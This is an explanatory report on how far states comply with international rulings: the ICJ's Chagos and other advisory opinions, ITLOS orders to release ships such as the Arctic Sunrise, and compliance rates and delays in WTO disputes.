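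In May 2019 the Assembly demanded that the United Kingdom withdraw unconditionally within six months. The vote was 116 to six with 56 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Welcomes International Court of Justice Opinion on Chagos Archipelago* (2019). That was 22 more votes in favour than the request for the opinion received two years earlier, so the opinion probably persuaded some governments. The British and American delegates objected, with some justification, that the resolution went beyond the opinion. The Court had set no deadline, and had said that the islands were part of Mauritius when the United Kingdom detached them in 1965. The text of the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the legal consequences* (2019), states in the present tense that they form "an integral part" of Mauritius's territory.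 The British were still there when the deadline passed in November 2019.

The opinion had more effect in a case to which the United Kingdom was not a party. Mauritius wanted a sea boundary with the Maldives, which lie north of Chagos, and the two states took the matter to a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The Maldives objected that the chamber would first have to decide who owned Chagos. International courts do not normally decide cases that would require them to rule on the rights of an absent state, so an unresolved dispute over sovereignty would have stopped the proceedings.

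The chamber rejected the objection in January 2021. Its judgment, ITLOS's *Delimitation Mauritius/Maldives* (2021), distinguishes an opinion's binding character from its authority. The ICJ's findings in an opinion "carry no less weight and authority than those in judgments", because the judges reach them with the same care. The chamber held that Mauritius's sovereignty could be inferred from those findings and that the British claim was contrary to them. It therefore treated Mauritius as the coastal state and drew the boundary in 2023.

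The chamber also accepted that no court can settle a dispute between two states without the consent of both. Its ruling bound only Mauritius and the Maldives, but it seems to have left little or nothing of the British claim. According to the tribunal's press release, ITLOS's *Special Chamber finds that it has jurisdiction to adjudicate upon the dispute* (2021), the chamber thought that the missed deadline of November 2019 strengthened its finding against the British claim. This step looks especially weak, because the Assembly's demand wasn't binding and failing to meet it showed that the United Kingdom disagreed, not that its claim was bad. Only Bernard Oxman, the judge appointed by the Maldives, voted against the chamber on sovereignty.

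### The treaty of May 2025

The United Kingdom opened talks with Mauritius in late 2022, and they signed a treaty on 22 May 2025. The treaty recognises Mauritius as sovereign over the whole Chagos archipelago. The United Kingdom would keep the powers it needs to run the base on Diego Garcia for an initial 99 years. It would pay £165 million a year for the first three years and £120 million from the fourth, according to Nation.Cymru's *Draft law to ‘end fog of uncertainty’ over Chagos Islands rejected*. Mauritius could resettle the other islands but not Diego Garcia.

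The treaty is not in force because the United Kingdom has not ratified it. In January 2026 the British government delayed a House of Lords debate after Conservatives argued that ratification would breach a 1966 agreement with the United States about the base, according to Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026). President Trump, who had earlier supported the treaty, turned against it. In April the government paused the bill to put the treaty into British law, saying it could not proceed without American support, and the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. *Chagos Islands Deal Review* (Santos, 2026) notes that a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose but has no general duty to ratify it. Abandoning the treaty would leave the Court's 2019 findings in place.

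Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, met his Mauritian counterpart, Navin Ramgoolam, on 4 November and agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026). Burnham has mentioned the September 2026 agreement on Greenland as a possible model. Mauritian critics point out that Denmark keeps sovereignty over Greenland under that agreement, so it is unclear who would be in Denmark's position in Chagos, according to allAfrica's *S'inspirer du Groenland, une fausse bonne idée* (2026). On 17 November Ramgoolam told his parliament that Mauritius was considering every option under international law, and cited the ICJ's opinion, the Assembly's resolution and both of the chamber's judgments, according to allAfrica's *L'île réclame des actes et se prépare à une bataille juridique* (2026). Ten days later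 his foreign minister repeated the December deadline, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago Agreement Deal* (2026).

British ministers defend the Chagos agreement as a way to secure the base, not as obedience to the opinion. The Foreign Office told MPs in September 2026 that long-term control of the base is "the entire basis" for the agreement, according to UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026). The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, called legal uncertainty over the base "a risk not worth taking", according to Storey's *UK to 'press ahead' with Chagos negotiations*. His predecessor, John Healey, warned in May 2025 that without a deal the government could start losing legal rulings within weeks.

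That fear is the most plausible explanation for what the opinion achieved. The United Kingdom could ignore the opinion itself, but after 2021 it had to expect other judges to rely on it in cases with binding results. The British held out for more than three years after the opinion but began to negotiate less than two years after the chamber's ruling. This timing fits the explanation but does not prove it, because other things had also changed, and British critics of the treaty doubt that any court could have made a binding ruling on sovereignty. The pressure has also been too weak to overcome American opposition, since the United Kingdom still governs the islands almost eight years after the Court told it to leave.

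### Unpaid peacekeepers and an immune expert

Two older opinions help distinguish the effect of an opinion's legal status from the effect of the state's power. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union refused to pay its share of the UN forces in Egypt and the Congo, and France refused to pay for the Congo. They argued that the General Assembly could not make members pay for such missions. The Assembly asked the Court whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which Article 17 of the UN Charter obliges members to share. On 20 July 1962 the Court said yes, by nine votes to five, and in December the Assembly accepted the opinion.

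The Soviet Union and France still did not pay. Although the opinion was advisory, members were legally bound to pay, and under Article 19 of the Charter a member that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. When the Soviet Union reached that point in 1964, the United States demanded that the Assembly apply the rule, and the Soviet Union threatened to leave the UN. The Assembly avoided votes for almost a whole session. In August 1965 the United States gave way, but reserved the right to withhold payments itself in future. A binding judgment against the Soviet Union would have been hard to enforce for the same reason.

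In Cumaraswamy, by contrast, Malaysia had much less at stake. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's independent expert on judges and lawyers. After he criticised the Malaysian courts in a magazine interview in 1995, companies sued him in Malaysia for defamation and claimed huge damages. The UN said he was immune because he had spoken in his official role, but the Malaysian courts let the lawsuits go ahead. Under the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, if the UN and a member disagree, they must ask the ICJ for an opinion and accept it as decisive.

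The Court found on 29 April 1999 that Cumaraswamy was immune and that the Malaysian government should have told its courts so. In 2000 the High Court in Kuala Lumpur struck out one of the lawsuits because he was immune. The opinion was advisory, but Malaysia had agreed beforehand to follow it, as a state does when it accepts the Court's jurisdiction. This fits the idea that prior consent makes compliance more likely. But it is one case, and a government gives up very little by letting a defamation suit fail.

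### The climate opinion

On 23 July 2025 the Court gave a unanimous opinion on climate change, which the General Assembly had requested by consensus after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. It held that states have binding duties to protect the climate under both treaties and customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. A state must use its best efforts to prevent significant harm, and its national climate plan must be capable of helping to limit warming to 1.5°C. Licensing or subsidising fossil fuels can breach these duties, and a state that breaches them may owe compensation if an injured state can prove a sufficient causal link between the breach and the harm. The United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave the UN climate convention, but customary law would still bind it because that law also applies outside the treaties.

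No single state lost, so there is no act of compliance to look for. The early evidence is about how others use the opinion. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights referred to it in a case about Norwegian oil licences. The court held that states must assess the emissions from burning oil before they allow its extraction, but found that Norway had not violated the applicants' rights. In January 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had not done enough to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, and ordered it to set binding emission targets. The Dutch judges drew on the opinion, but their ruling rested mainly on European human rights law, which already bound the Netherlands.

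Negotiators have made less use of the opinion. At the UN climate conference in Belém in November 2025, small island states wanted the decisions to refer to it. Arab governments objected, and the main decision did not mention it. In early 2026 Vanuatu circulated a draft General Assembly resolution to follow up the opinion, and the United States urged other governments to oppose it.

### How an opinion gains effect

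The Assembly cannot order the United Kingdom out of Chagos, but it can direct the UN's own staff. After the 2019 resolution, the UN changed its world map to show the islands as part of Mauritius. In 2021, despite British opposition, the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, stopped recognising stamps from the British Indian Ocean Territory, the British name for the islands. These losses are small, but each makes the British position harder to maintain.

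Other governments may also change their conduct. In the 2024 opinion the judges held that all states must not recognise Israel's unlawful presence in the occupied Palestinian territory as legal or help to maintain it, including through trade. Ireland's government said the opinion had changed its legal assessment of a ban on imports from Israeli settlements, and it drafted one in 2025. Slovenia and Spain banned such imports that year. Most of Israel's trading partners did not, and the bans have not made Israel leave.

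Advisory opinions get most of their legal effect from the courts that rely on them. Mauritius told the Hamburg chamber that the Court of Justice of the European Union had accepted the ICJ's findings as conclusive in two cases, one about Western Sahara and one about the labelling of goods from Israeli settlements. The chamber said more cautiously that the EU judges had given the findings "due importance", without calling them binding. Either way, the effect on an importer is much the same, because the EU court's own judgments are binding.

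### Why the comparison with judgments is imperfect

An advisory case has no defendant, so the Court can give an opinion on a dispute even if the state most affected would not consent to an ordinary case. Israel, for example, ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1985, and the United Kingdom's acceptance excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries such as Mauritius. Because opinions include these disputes and judgments mostly don't, states' compliance with opinions looks worse by comparison. A state that takes little part in the proceedings can also claim more credibly that the judges got the facts wrong, as Israel's Supreme Court did in 2005.

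The states concerned also differ. Of the five opinions in the table, four involved a permanent member of the Security Council or Israel, which can rely on the American veto. The closest comparison is between the opinions and judgments that called for a state to leave territory. Thailand, Libya and Nigeria all withdrew their troops within four years of the judgments against them, while Britain and Israel, which were the subjects of advisory opinions, have not left. But none of the three states that withdrew was a major power, and Libya had agreed to take its dispute to court.

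A fairer test compares advisory opinions with binding decisions against powerful or well-protected states, and there the difference in compliance largely disappears. Russia ignored the 2022 order to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and Israel has largely ignored the binding orders in South Africa's case as well as the two opinions. Malaysia is the only state in the table without that kind of protection and the only one that had promised in advance to accept the answer, so its case cannot show whether the lack of protection or the promise mattered more.

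## Do states release ships when a law of the sea tribunal orders it?

States usually release a ship when the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) orders it, but some take months or years. Russia gave back a Japanese fishing boat within weeks in 2007. It kept a Greenpeace ship for more than six months after a 2013 order, and three Ukrainian naval vessels for almost six months after a 2019 order. These cases are useful for studying compliance because anyone can see whether a ship has left port.

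### How prompt release works

A coastal state may board and arrest foreign boats that break its fishing laws in its exclusive economic zone. A boat that lies in port for a year while the courts hear the case can cost its owner more than the fine. The law of the sea convention therefore requires the state to release the boat promptly in return for a reasonable bond, and applies the same rule to some ships held for pollution.

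If the coastal state refuses, or asks for too much money, the two governments have ten days from the detention to agree on a court. After that the flag state, where the ship is registered, can apply to ITLOS or authorise the shipowner's lawyers to apply on its behalf. Under the Tribunal's current rules, the hearing must open within 15 days of the application and the judgment must come within 14 days of the hearing's end. In the eight prompt release judgments up to 2007, the judges took 21 to 31 days from the application.

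The judges decide whether the detaining state has failed to release the ship for a reasonable bond. If so, they set the bond. They consider how serious the alleged offence is, what penalties the local law allows, what the ship and its cargo are worth, and how large a bond the state has demanded. If the local courts later convict, the state can take the fine from the bond.

### From the Saiga to the Tominmaru

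| Ship | Held by | Judgment | Security set by the Tribunal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saiga | Guinea | 4 December 1997 | $400,000, plus fuel already unloaded | Released after 86 days |
| Camouco | France | 7 February 2000 | 8 million francs | Released |
| Monte Confurco | France | 18 December 2000 | 18 million francs, half covered by the catch | Released |
| Grand Prince | France | 20 April 2001 | None, no jurisdiction | France kept the ship |
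| Volga | Australia | 23 December 2002 | A$1.92 million | Owner apparently never paid, ship forfeited |
| Juno Trader | Guinea-Bissau | 18 December 2004 | €300,000 | Released |
| Hoshinmaru | Russia | 6 August 2007 | 10 million roubles | Released the same month |
| Tominmaru | Russia | 6 August 2007 | None, ship already confiscated | Russia kept the ship |

The Tribunal ordered a release in six of the eight cases, and the detaining states released five of those ships. Australia did not release the sixth, the Volga, but this was not disobedience because it had no duty to do so until it received the bond. The judgments still set back some detaining states. The Tribunal cut the security they had demanded by between 42% and 68% in the two cases against France, as well as in the Volga and Hoshinmaru cases.

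The Tribunal's first case concerned the Saiga, a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. The owners' side posted the guarantee six days after the judgment, but Guinea objected to the wording and did not release the ship until 28 February 1998. In a second case over the arrest itself, the judges said in 1999 that a release 80 days after the guarantee was not prompt, but they did not find Guinea in breach on this point, because the delay was not all its fault. They awarded Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, the flag state, about $2.1 million for the unlawful arrest.

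A bond protects the coastal state against losing a fine, but not against further poaching. In the Volga case, Australia wanted the owner to deposit an extra A$1 million, which it would return if the ship carried a tracking device and obeyed the fishing rules while the legal proceedings continued. The judges refused because they thought a bond could cover only the alleged offence. Australia had some reason to worry, since France had released the Camouco in 2000 and arrested it again two years later, when the ship was back in French waters in the Southern Ocean under a different name.

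A state can also avoid having to release a ship if its courts finish confiscating it before the tribunal rules. Japan applied for the release of the Tominmaru in July 2007, after lower Russian courts had confiscated it. Russia's Supreme Court rejected the owner's last appeal five days after the tribunal's hearing in Hamburg. The tribunal then decided that Japan's request no longer had a purpose. It warned that states must not use confiscation to avoid the duty of prompt release, but did not find that Russia had done so.

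Equatorial Guinea avoided a prompt release judgment in 2022 by handing the detained ship to another state. Its navy had seized the Heroic Idun, a supertanker registered in the Marshall Islands, in August at Nigeria's request. ITLOS's *The M/T "Heroic Idun" (No. 2) Case* (2026) records that the owners paid a fine of about €2 million on 4 October, but the ship stayed in detention. The Marshall Islands applied for prompt release in November. Equatorial Guinea handed the ship and crew to Nigeria on 11 November, before the judges could hear the case, and the Marshall Islands withdrew its application. Nigeria held the ship and crew until 27 May 2023.

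The two governments then agreed to put the seizure before a special chamber of the Tribunal, which ruled on 27 May 2026, three years after Nigeria released the ship. The judges found unanimously that Equatorial Guinea had no adequate grounds to suspect piracy and had violated the freedom of navigation. They held by four votes to one that the forced transfer to Nigeria also broke the convention. The compensation is about $12.1 million plus the €2 million fine, before interest. The largest items are $5.9 million for lost hire and $4.2 million for what the crew suffered. There is no public sign yet that Equatorial Guinea has paid.

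### Orders while a case is pending

Prompt release covers only some offences, chiefly illegal fishing. If a ship is held for any other reason, its flag state has to bring an ordinary case and ask for provisional measures. Arbitrators hear most such cases, and appointing them can take months, so the convention lets ITLOS issue urgent orders in the meantime. The judges need to find only that the arbitrators probably have jurisdiction and that the matter is urgent, much as the ICJ does in its own cases.

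| Ship | Order | What the Tribunal required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARA Libertad | 15 December 2012 | Ghana must release the ship unconditionally | Sailed four days later |
| Arctic Sunrise | 22 November 2013 | Russia must free the ship and 30 people for €3.6 million | People left within about five weeks, ship freed after more than six months |
| Enrica Lexie | 24 August 2015 | Italy and India must suspend criminal proceedings | India's Supreme Court did so in two days |
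| Three Ukrainian naval vessels | 25 May 2019 | Russia must free the ships and 24 servicemen | Servicemen home after 105 days, ships after 177 |
| San Padre Pio | 6 July 2019 | Nigeria must free a tanker, its cargo and four officers for $14 million | Ship sailed about two years later |

In October 2012 a Ghanaian court detained the ARA Libertad, an Argentine navy training ship, in the port of Tema at the request of NML Capital, a hedge fund trying to collect on Argentina's defaulted bonds. Ghana's government had no quarrel with Argentina, and its legal adviser had told the court that a warship is immune, but the government couldn't overrule the judge. The unanimous order from the tribunal in Hamburg gave it a legal reason to let the ship go. A state can comply very quickly when it has little interest of its own in resisting.

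India had more at stake in the Enrica Lexie case. In February 2012, two Italian marines guarding the tanker shot dead two Indian fishermen off Kerala. Italy asked the Tribunal to stop the Indian prosecution and let both men await the arbitrators' ruling in Italy. The judges instead ordered both countries to suspend their court proceedings. One marine was already in Italy for medical treatment. The other went home in May 2016, after the arbitrators told the two governments to cooperate on relaxing his bail conditions.

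In May 2020 the arbitrators held that the marines had immunity and that India could not try them. They also held that Italy had interfered with the Indian boat's freedom of navigation and owed compensation. Webb writes that the tribunal ordered India to pay, but the money came from Italy. In June 2021 India's Supreme Court quashed the criminal case and directed 40 million rupees to the heirs of each fisherman and 20 million to the boat's owner. This is one of the more impressive cases of compliance with a law of the sea award, because India gave up a prosecution over the deaths of two of its own citizens, though only after it had secured the compensation.

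Nigeria responded much more slowly to the San Padre Pio order. Its navy had arrested the Swiss-registered tanker in January 2018 on suspicion of illegal fuel trading. The ship left only in July 2021, after Switzerland and Nigeria had signed a separate agreement to end the dispute.

### The Ukrainian naval vessels

On 25 November 2018 the Russian coast guard fired on and seized two Ukrainian gunboats and a navy tug near the Kerch Strait, which connects the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov. Russia charged the 24 men aboard with crossing its border illegally. It refused to attend the tribunal's hearing in Hamburg, arguing that both countries had excluded disputes about military activities from the convention's compulsory procedures.

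In *Case Concerning the Detention of Three Ukrainian Naval Vessels* (2019), ITLOS ordered Russia to release two warships, an auxiliary vessel and their servicemen (Ishii, 2019), and asked for no bond. Of the 20 judges listed in the order, all but the Russian one voted for release. The judges thought that the seizure looked more like law enforcement, and Russia's own criminal charges were good evidence of this.

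Russia released the Ukrainian servicemen on 7 September 2019 in an exchange of 35 prisoners from each side. It returned the vessels on 18 November, three weeks before a summit in Paris about the war in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine's navy chief complained that the Russians had removed even the lamps, sockets and toilets, which Russia's security service denied. Russia did not describe either step as compliance with the Tribunal's order, which had required it to free the servicemen immediately and without getting anything in return.

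### The Arctic Sunrise

*The Arctic Sunrise Incident*, by Oude Elferink, describes how this case began. On 18 September 2013, Greenpeace activists from the Arctic Sunrise, a ship registered in the Netherlands, tried to climb the Prirazlomnaya oil platform in Russia's exclusive economic zone. One activist later said they had planned to shut the platform down for up to three weeks. The coast guard fired warning shots and arrested two climbers. The next day, armed officials boarded the ship from a helicopter and took it to Murmansk, where the authorities charged everyone aboard.

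Russia's legal grounds changed. Officials first spoke of terrorism, then a district court cited piracy. Russia also relied on its rights over resources and installations in its exclusive economic zone. The Netherlands replied that only the flag state could authorise a boarding, and started an arbitration on 4 October.

On 21 October the Netherlands asked ITLOS for provisional measures. According to ITLOS's *The "Arctic Sunrise" Case*, Russia replied a day later that when it joined the convention, it had refused binding procedures for disputes about law enforcement in waters where it has sovereign rights. It said it would therefore not take part in the case but was ready to keep looking for a solution. The Tribunal decided that Russia's declaration could not exclude more than the convention allows. The convention lets states exclude law enforcement disputes only if they concern fishing or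 marine research, and this dispute concerned neither.

On 22 November the judges ordered Russia, by 19 votes to two, to free the ship and all 30 people and let them leave the country once the Netherlands posted a €3.6 million bank guarantee. The Netherlands did so a week later. Russian courts had begun to grant the detainees bail a few days before the order, but none of them could go home yet. On 18 December the Russian parliament passed an amnesty, and the foreign activists left by the end of the month. Investigators released the ship in June 2014, and it sailed on 1 August.

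The arbitrators ruled in August 2015 that the boarding, arrest and detention had been unlawful. In July 2017 they set compensation at €5.4 million. Russia had boycotted this case as well and rejected the award. But on 17 May 2019 the two governments announced a settlement under which Russia paid €2.7 million, half of what the arbitrators had set.

### Does a release count if the state rejects the order?

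Compliance does not depend on a state's reasons, so it makes no difference that Russia called its release of the activists an amnesty. Timing does matter, and the order required Russia to release the ship and the activists once it had the guarantee. Russia released the activists about a month late and the ship half a year late. In 2015 the arbitrators also held that Russia had breached the Tribunal's order, as well as the convention's rules on navigation. "Late compliance after a breach" describes the outcome fairly well. Russia fails Paulson's stricter test, both in the Arctic Sunrise case and over the Ukrainian vessels, because it did not accept the orders.

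The evidence on whether the order caused the release is mixed. The amnesty marked the twentieth anniversary of Russia's constitution and covered thousands of people. It came seven weeks before the Winter Olympics in Sochi, when Russia had good reason to free prisoners whose detention was embarrassing. Russian courts had also begun granting bail before the order. But Russia could have amnestied the activists and kept the ship, and it had no domestic reason to pay the Netherlands anything in 2019. The order and the awards probably had little influence on when the activists went home and more on the later payment.

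### Webb's count of law of the sea cases

Webb counts 15 cases that ended in a final decision by ITLOS or by arbitrators under the convention, and finds that states appear to have complied with all but one, generally quite quickly. The exception is China, which rejected the 2016 South China Sea award. The compliance rate of 93% is far above the 38% for recent ICJ judgments.

Her count is weaker evidence of how states behaved than the percentage suggests. She describes what states did after only three of the 14 favourable cases (the Arctic Sunrise, the Enrica Lexie, and the sea boundary between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire) and only lists the other 11 in a footnote. Her list starts in 2004, so it leaves out the Saiga and the French cases. It also omits the 2019 Norstar judgment against Italy.

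Two of the 14 rulings counted as complied with imposed no duty. The Tominmaru was already lost, and in the Louisa case of 2013 the Tribunal had no jurisdiction. Without them, states complied in 12 of 13 cases (92%). The Arctic Sunrise is at best partial compliance, since Russia paid half the award. In 2015 arbitrators found that the United Kingdom had broken the convention by declaring a marine reserve around the Chagos Islands without properly consulting Mauritius, and the reserve stayed in place. If neither case counts as full compliance, the rate drops to 10 of 13 (77%). If Guinea-Bissau and São Tomé and Príncipe also failed to pay the compensation they owed in two ship cases, it would be 8 of 13 (62%). That is still well above the ICJ's rate, though the comparison is rough because the ICJ's rate covers a different period.

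Phan (2019) likewise concludes that states have carried out an overwhelming majority of decisions under the convention, including permanent members of the Security Council that lost cases brought without their agreement. The best examples are France, which returned two boats accused of poaching, and Russia, which returned the Hoshinmaru, though neither country gave up much by doing so.

### Why the record is better than the ICJ's

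Webb suggests that law of the sea disputes are often technical and depend on a single issue. This fits the boundary cases, which make up five of the 14 cases she counts as successes. Twenty-four days after their judgment, Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire announced a joint committee to implement it. Phan and Nguyen (2017), in *The South China Sea Arbitration*, note that Myanmar amended its claim to the seabed after its case with Bangladesh. Guilfoyle and Klein, in *Written evidence (UNC0001)*, think that states comply with most maritime boundary awards for commercial reasons. A government that wants companies to drill for oil or gas must be able to offer them a licence that nobody will challenge, so it may prefer an unwelcome boundary to an open dispute.

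A state may delay complying even when the question before the tribunal is narrow, though. Russia took 105 days to free 24 sailors after a tribunal ordered their release, because it could trade them for something.

She also suggests that parties comply more because they can choose between the ICJ, ITLOS and arbitration. But the respondent often has no real choice, because arbitration is the default even for a state that wants no case at all. Russia's record is a better test of whether consent matters, because Russia had specifically accepted the Tribunal's role in prompt release but not in disputes like the one over the Arctic Sunrise. It argued both Japanese cases in 2007 and promptly obeyed the judgment it lost, but it stayed away from the Arctic Sunrise case in 2013. Prior consent may explain the difference, but the stakes also differed. The Hoshinmaru's owner was accused of misreporting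 a catch, while Greenpeace had tried to stop Russia's first Arctic offshore oil platform.

The bond is probably the best explanation for the releases in the fishing cases. A state loses little by releasing a boat, because the bond covers the money it might win in court and it no longer has to guard the boat and feed the crew. The government also doesn't have to admit that the arrest was wrong, because the Tribunal does not rule on that. A bond makes much less difference when a state wants something other than money. Russia did not release the Arctic Sunrise in return for the €3.6 million bond, and Ghana released the Libertad without any security.

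The judges also refuse many requests for orders, so those cases don't show whether a state would comply. Mexico had held the Zheng He, a dredging ship registered in Luxembourg, and its crew of 36 since November 2023 over some $96 million in customs duties, according to Courthouse News. Luxembourg asked the Tribunal for help in June 2024 (ITLOS 2024), but on 27 July the judges found no urgency and refused to issue an order.

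In November 2026 the Tribunal refused, by 18 votes to three, to halt the Sea Lion oil project north of the Falkland Islands, because it could not judge Argentina's complaints without deciding who owns the islands. Eurasia Review's *The Sea Lion Order* points out that the Tribunal did record a British assurance that there would be no drilling before 21 March 2027. Drilling before that date would breach the assurance but would not violate an order of the Tribunal.

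The Tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber granted provisional measures to two deep-sea mining companies on 18 July 2026. The measures require the International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining of the international seabed, to give the companies the information they asked for in its inquiries into their contracts, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). The Authority depends on the convention for its existence and can hardly refuse, so its compliance would be weak evidence of how states behave.

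## How often, and how fast, do WTO members comply with rulings against them?

By the most plausible counts, WTO members eventually comply with roughly 80 to 90% of the rulings against them, but they can take years. Since December 2019, a losing member has also been able to stop a ruling from becoming binding. *Informing WTO Reform* (Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste, 2020) counts 623 WTO disputes from January 1995 to July 2020, treating each complaining member separately, compared with 178 at the ICJ since 1947.

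### Where a losing member can gain time

Each step after a panel's ruling has a time limit, but a government that wants to keep its trade barrier can use most of the steps to delay.

| Step | Time allowed | How the loser gains time |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 60 days for a panel report | Appeals, which used to add a few months and now has no end |
| Reasonable period to comply | Guideline of at most 15 months | Asks for the full period, or agrees an extension with the winner |
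| Compliance panel | 90 days | Makes a small change, says it is enough, and appeals if the panel disagrees |
| Arbitration on the amount of retaliation | 60 days | Disputes the winner's figure |

A member may take the full 15 months to comply and then make a change that the winner rejects. The compliance panel then takes 90 days, an appeal up to 90 more, adoption of the compliance ruling another 30, and arbitration 60. Even if everyone meets the deadlines, the winner waits about two years after the original ruling is adopted before it can retaliate. Panels often run late, and Hoekman and colleagues found that they overran their limits by more than the Appellate Body did.

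The winner could in theory ask to retaliate earlier. Under the rules, the Dispute Settlement Body must authorise retaliation within 30 days of the end of the reasonable period, when a compliance panel has barely started. The rules are unclear about whether the panel or retaliation should come first, so the two sides often agree that the winner will wait for the panel and keep its right to retaliate afterwards.

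A member that loses a case faces little penalty for delay. Retaliation is limited to the current harm, and the WTO does not normally make the member pay for sales that foreign exporters lost during the proceedings. A member can therefore benefit from a half-hearted first attempt to comply. In 2001 the European Union revised its duties on Indian bed linen. India successfully challenged the revision, and the EU issued another regulation in 2003.

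### How many members comply

The *Dispute Settlement Compliance Dataset (DISCOD)* (Yildirim 2019) is the most detailed record of what losing members did, covering 1995 to 2016. It lists the law, regulation or decision that carried out each ruling. Where there was none, it uses the date of a settlement or of the losing member's announcement that it had complied.

The European Union or the United States is the losing side in 88 entries of the main table. Yildirim marks eight of these as non-compliance, which gives a compliance rate of 91%. The eight concern only five subjects: European subsidies to Airbus, American subsidies to Boeing, and American rules on Cuban trademarks, online gambling and meat labels.

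Some of the other 80 entries overstate compliance. The EU never lifted its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, and in the three complaints about genetically modified crops the dataset records only the start of talks. The United States settled with Indonesia over clove cigarettes without lifting its ban on them, and it did not change the copyright rule the EU had challenged. The dataset also lists a 2002 measure as compliance in a case about Japanese steel, although the United States was still filing progress reports on that ruling in November 2026. Two entries understate compliance, because Congress repealed the meat labelling rule in December 2015. With these ten entries recoded, the rate is 84%.

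*Dispute Settlement as Rule Clarification or Enforcement?* (Sattler, Spilker and Bernauer, 2010) finds a much lower compliance rate of 55% for disputes filed up to 2006, with 144 cases of compliance after a ruling and 117 of non-compliance. In 80 of those 117, the winner did not start a further dispute over implementation. The paper's model assumes that these winners gave up, but it seems likely that many were satisfied. The paper also finds compliance with only five of 35 rulings on anti-dumping duties (extra tariffs on goods sold abroad too cheaply), while Yildirim names an implementing measure for most such rulings.

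| Count | What counts as compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yildirim, EU and US losses | Implementing measure, settlement or announcement | 80 of 88 (91%) |
| Yildirim, ten entries recoded | The loser changed the disputed rule | 74 of 88 (84%) |
| Sattler and colleagues | The loser accepted and carried out the ruling | 144 of 261 (55%) |
| Sattler and colleagues, silent winners satisfied | No further dispute over implementation | 224 of 261 (86%) |
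| The same, without safeguards | No further dispute over implementation | 148 of 185 (80%) |

The last row leaves out safeguards, which are temporary barriers against a surge of imports. They make up 74 of the 144 cases of compliance, probably because many countries complained about the same few measures. In Yildirim's dataset, one American proclamation ending steel tariffs in December 2003 counts as compliance with eight complaints. President George W. Bush signed it 24 days after the Appellate Body ruled against the tariffs, making it one of the fastest cases of compliance.

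Safeguards also expire. Yildirim's entries include an American quota on underwear from Costa Rica and an American safeguard on wheat gluten that ran out and were not renewed. The United States then complied, in that its conduct matched the rulings, but the rulings may have played no part in the change.

### Which rulings take longest

*Compliance with WTO Dispute Rulings* (Spilker 2012) measured the time from a ruling until the winner officially acknowledged that the loser had complied. It covers 96 rulings in disputes filed up to 2006. Cases with no acknowledgement yet stay in the data as unresolved, so the slowest ones are not left out.

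The method is a Cox model, which estimates how likely a member is to comply at a given moment if it has not already done so. In the formula h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(βx), h₀(t) is that likelihood for a reference case, here a tariff or quota on manufactured goods, and x is a feature of the dispute. When the disputed tariff or quota protected farm products instead, β was about −1.95. Since exp(−1.95) is about 0.14, the likelihood of compliance at any moment was about 86% lower.

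For manufactured goods behind a more complicated barrier, such as a subsidy or a safety standard, the chance of compliance in any given period was 90% lower than in the reference case. If that chance stayed constant over time, a dispute of this kind would take about ten times as long to end in compliance. The figure does not mean that 90% of the losing members never complied.

Spilker expected farm disputes over complicated barriers to be the slowest of all, but they took about as long as disputes with only one of these features. There were too few cases to tell the three groups apart. The working paper is an unfinished draft, and its comment on one graph contradicts the coefficients for farm tariffs, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

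Members also took longer to comply when the winner depended heavily on exports to them and when the dispute was between the United States and the European Union. Whether the loser was a democracy made no clear difference.

Complicated barriers may take longer to remove because a government has to rewrite a regulation rather than change a number. Spilker suspects that governments also choose such barriers because the delay gives a favoured industry more time. Either reason would lead to the same delay, so the data cannot distinguish between them.

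Sattler and colleagues studied whether the WTO procedure mainly clarifies unclear rules or mainly pressures members that break clear ones. If it mainly clarifies, disputes over complicated measures should often reach a panel but end there, because both sides then know what the law requires. If it mainly enforces, disputes involving a powerful industry should keep escalating even after the ruling.

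The researchers modelled a dispute as three decisions: the complainant decides whether to ask for a panel, the defendant decides whether to comply, and the complainant decides whether to continue the dispute. Because governments think ahead, the model estimates the last decision first and uses the result to explain the earlier ones. Farm disputes, which the researchers took to be the most political, were more likely to escalate at every stage. Losing defendants complied with 29 of 81 farm rulings, compared with 34 of 45 on advanced manufactured goods.

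But disputes over complicated measures also continued after the ruling, and losers complied with only 14 of 48 rulings on technical barriers. The researchers therefore thought the clarification view "probably too optimistic". The doubt about the 80 silent winners affects all of these counts.

### Compliance does not always restore trade

Exporters care less about whether the other government has changed its regulation than about whether they can sell their goods there again. In *Does Trade Comply?*, Hofmann and Kim compared these two outcomes in disputes from 1995 to 2010. They tracked the losing country's imports of the disputed products from the winner, from five years before the complaint to five years after the dispute ended. They counted a loser as having complied if it reported compliance to the Dispute Settlement Body and the winner did not object.

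In disputes that had gone to a panel, imports were lower afterwards than before and tended to keep falling, contrary to the expectation that they would rise after compliance. Imports did not change significantly in disputes settled without a panel.

Their explanation is that governments replace the barrier they lost with another one. Each additional investigation that a country opened into dumping, subsidies or import surges was associated with a fall of about 1.8% in its imports from the winner, and a 1% increase in its average tariff with a fall of about 9.5%. These figures cover the country's trade policy as a whole, so they do not show that the new barriers applied to the products in the dispute. The winner's exporters may also have lost their customers during the years of litigation.

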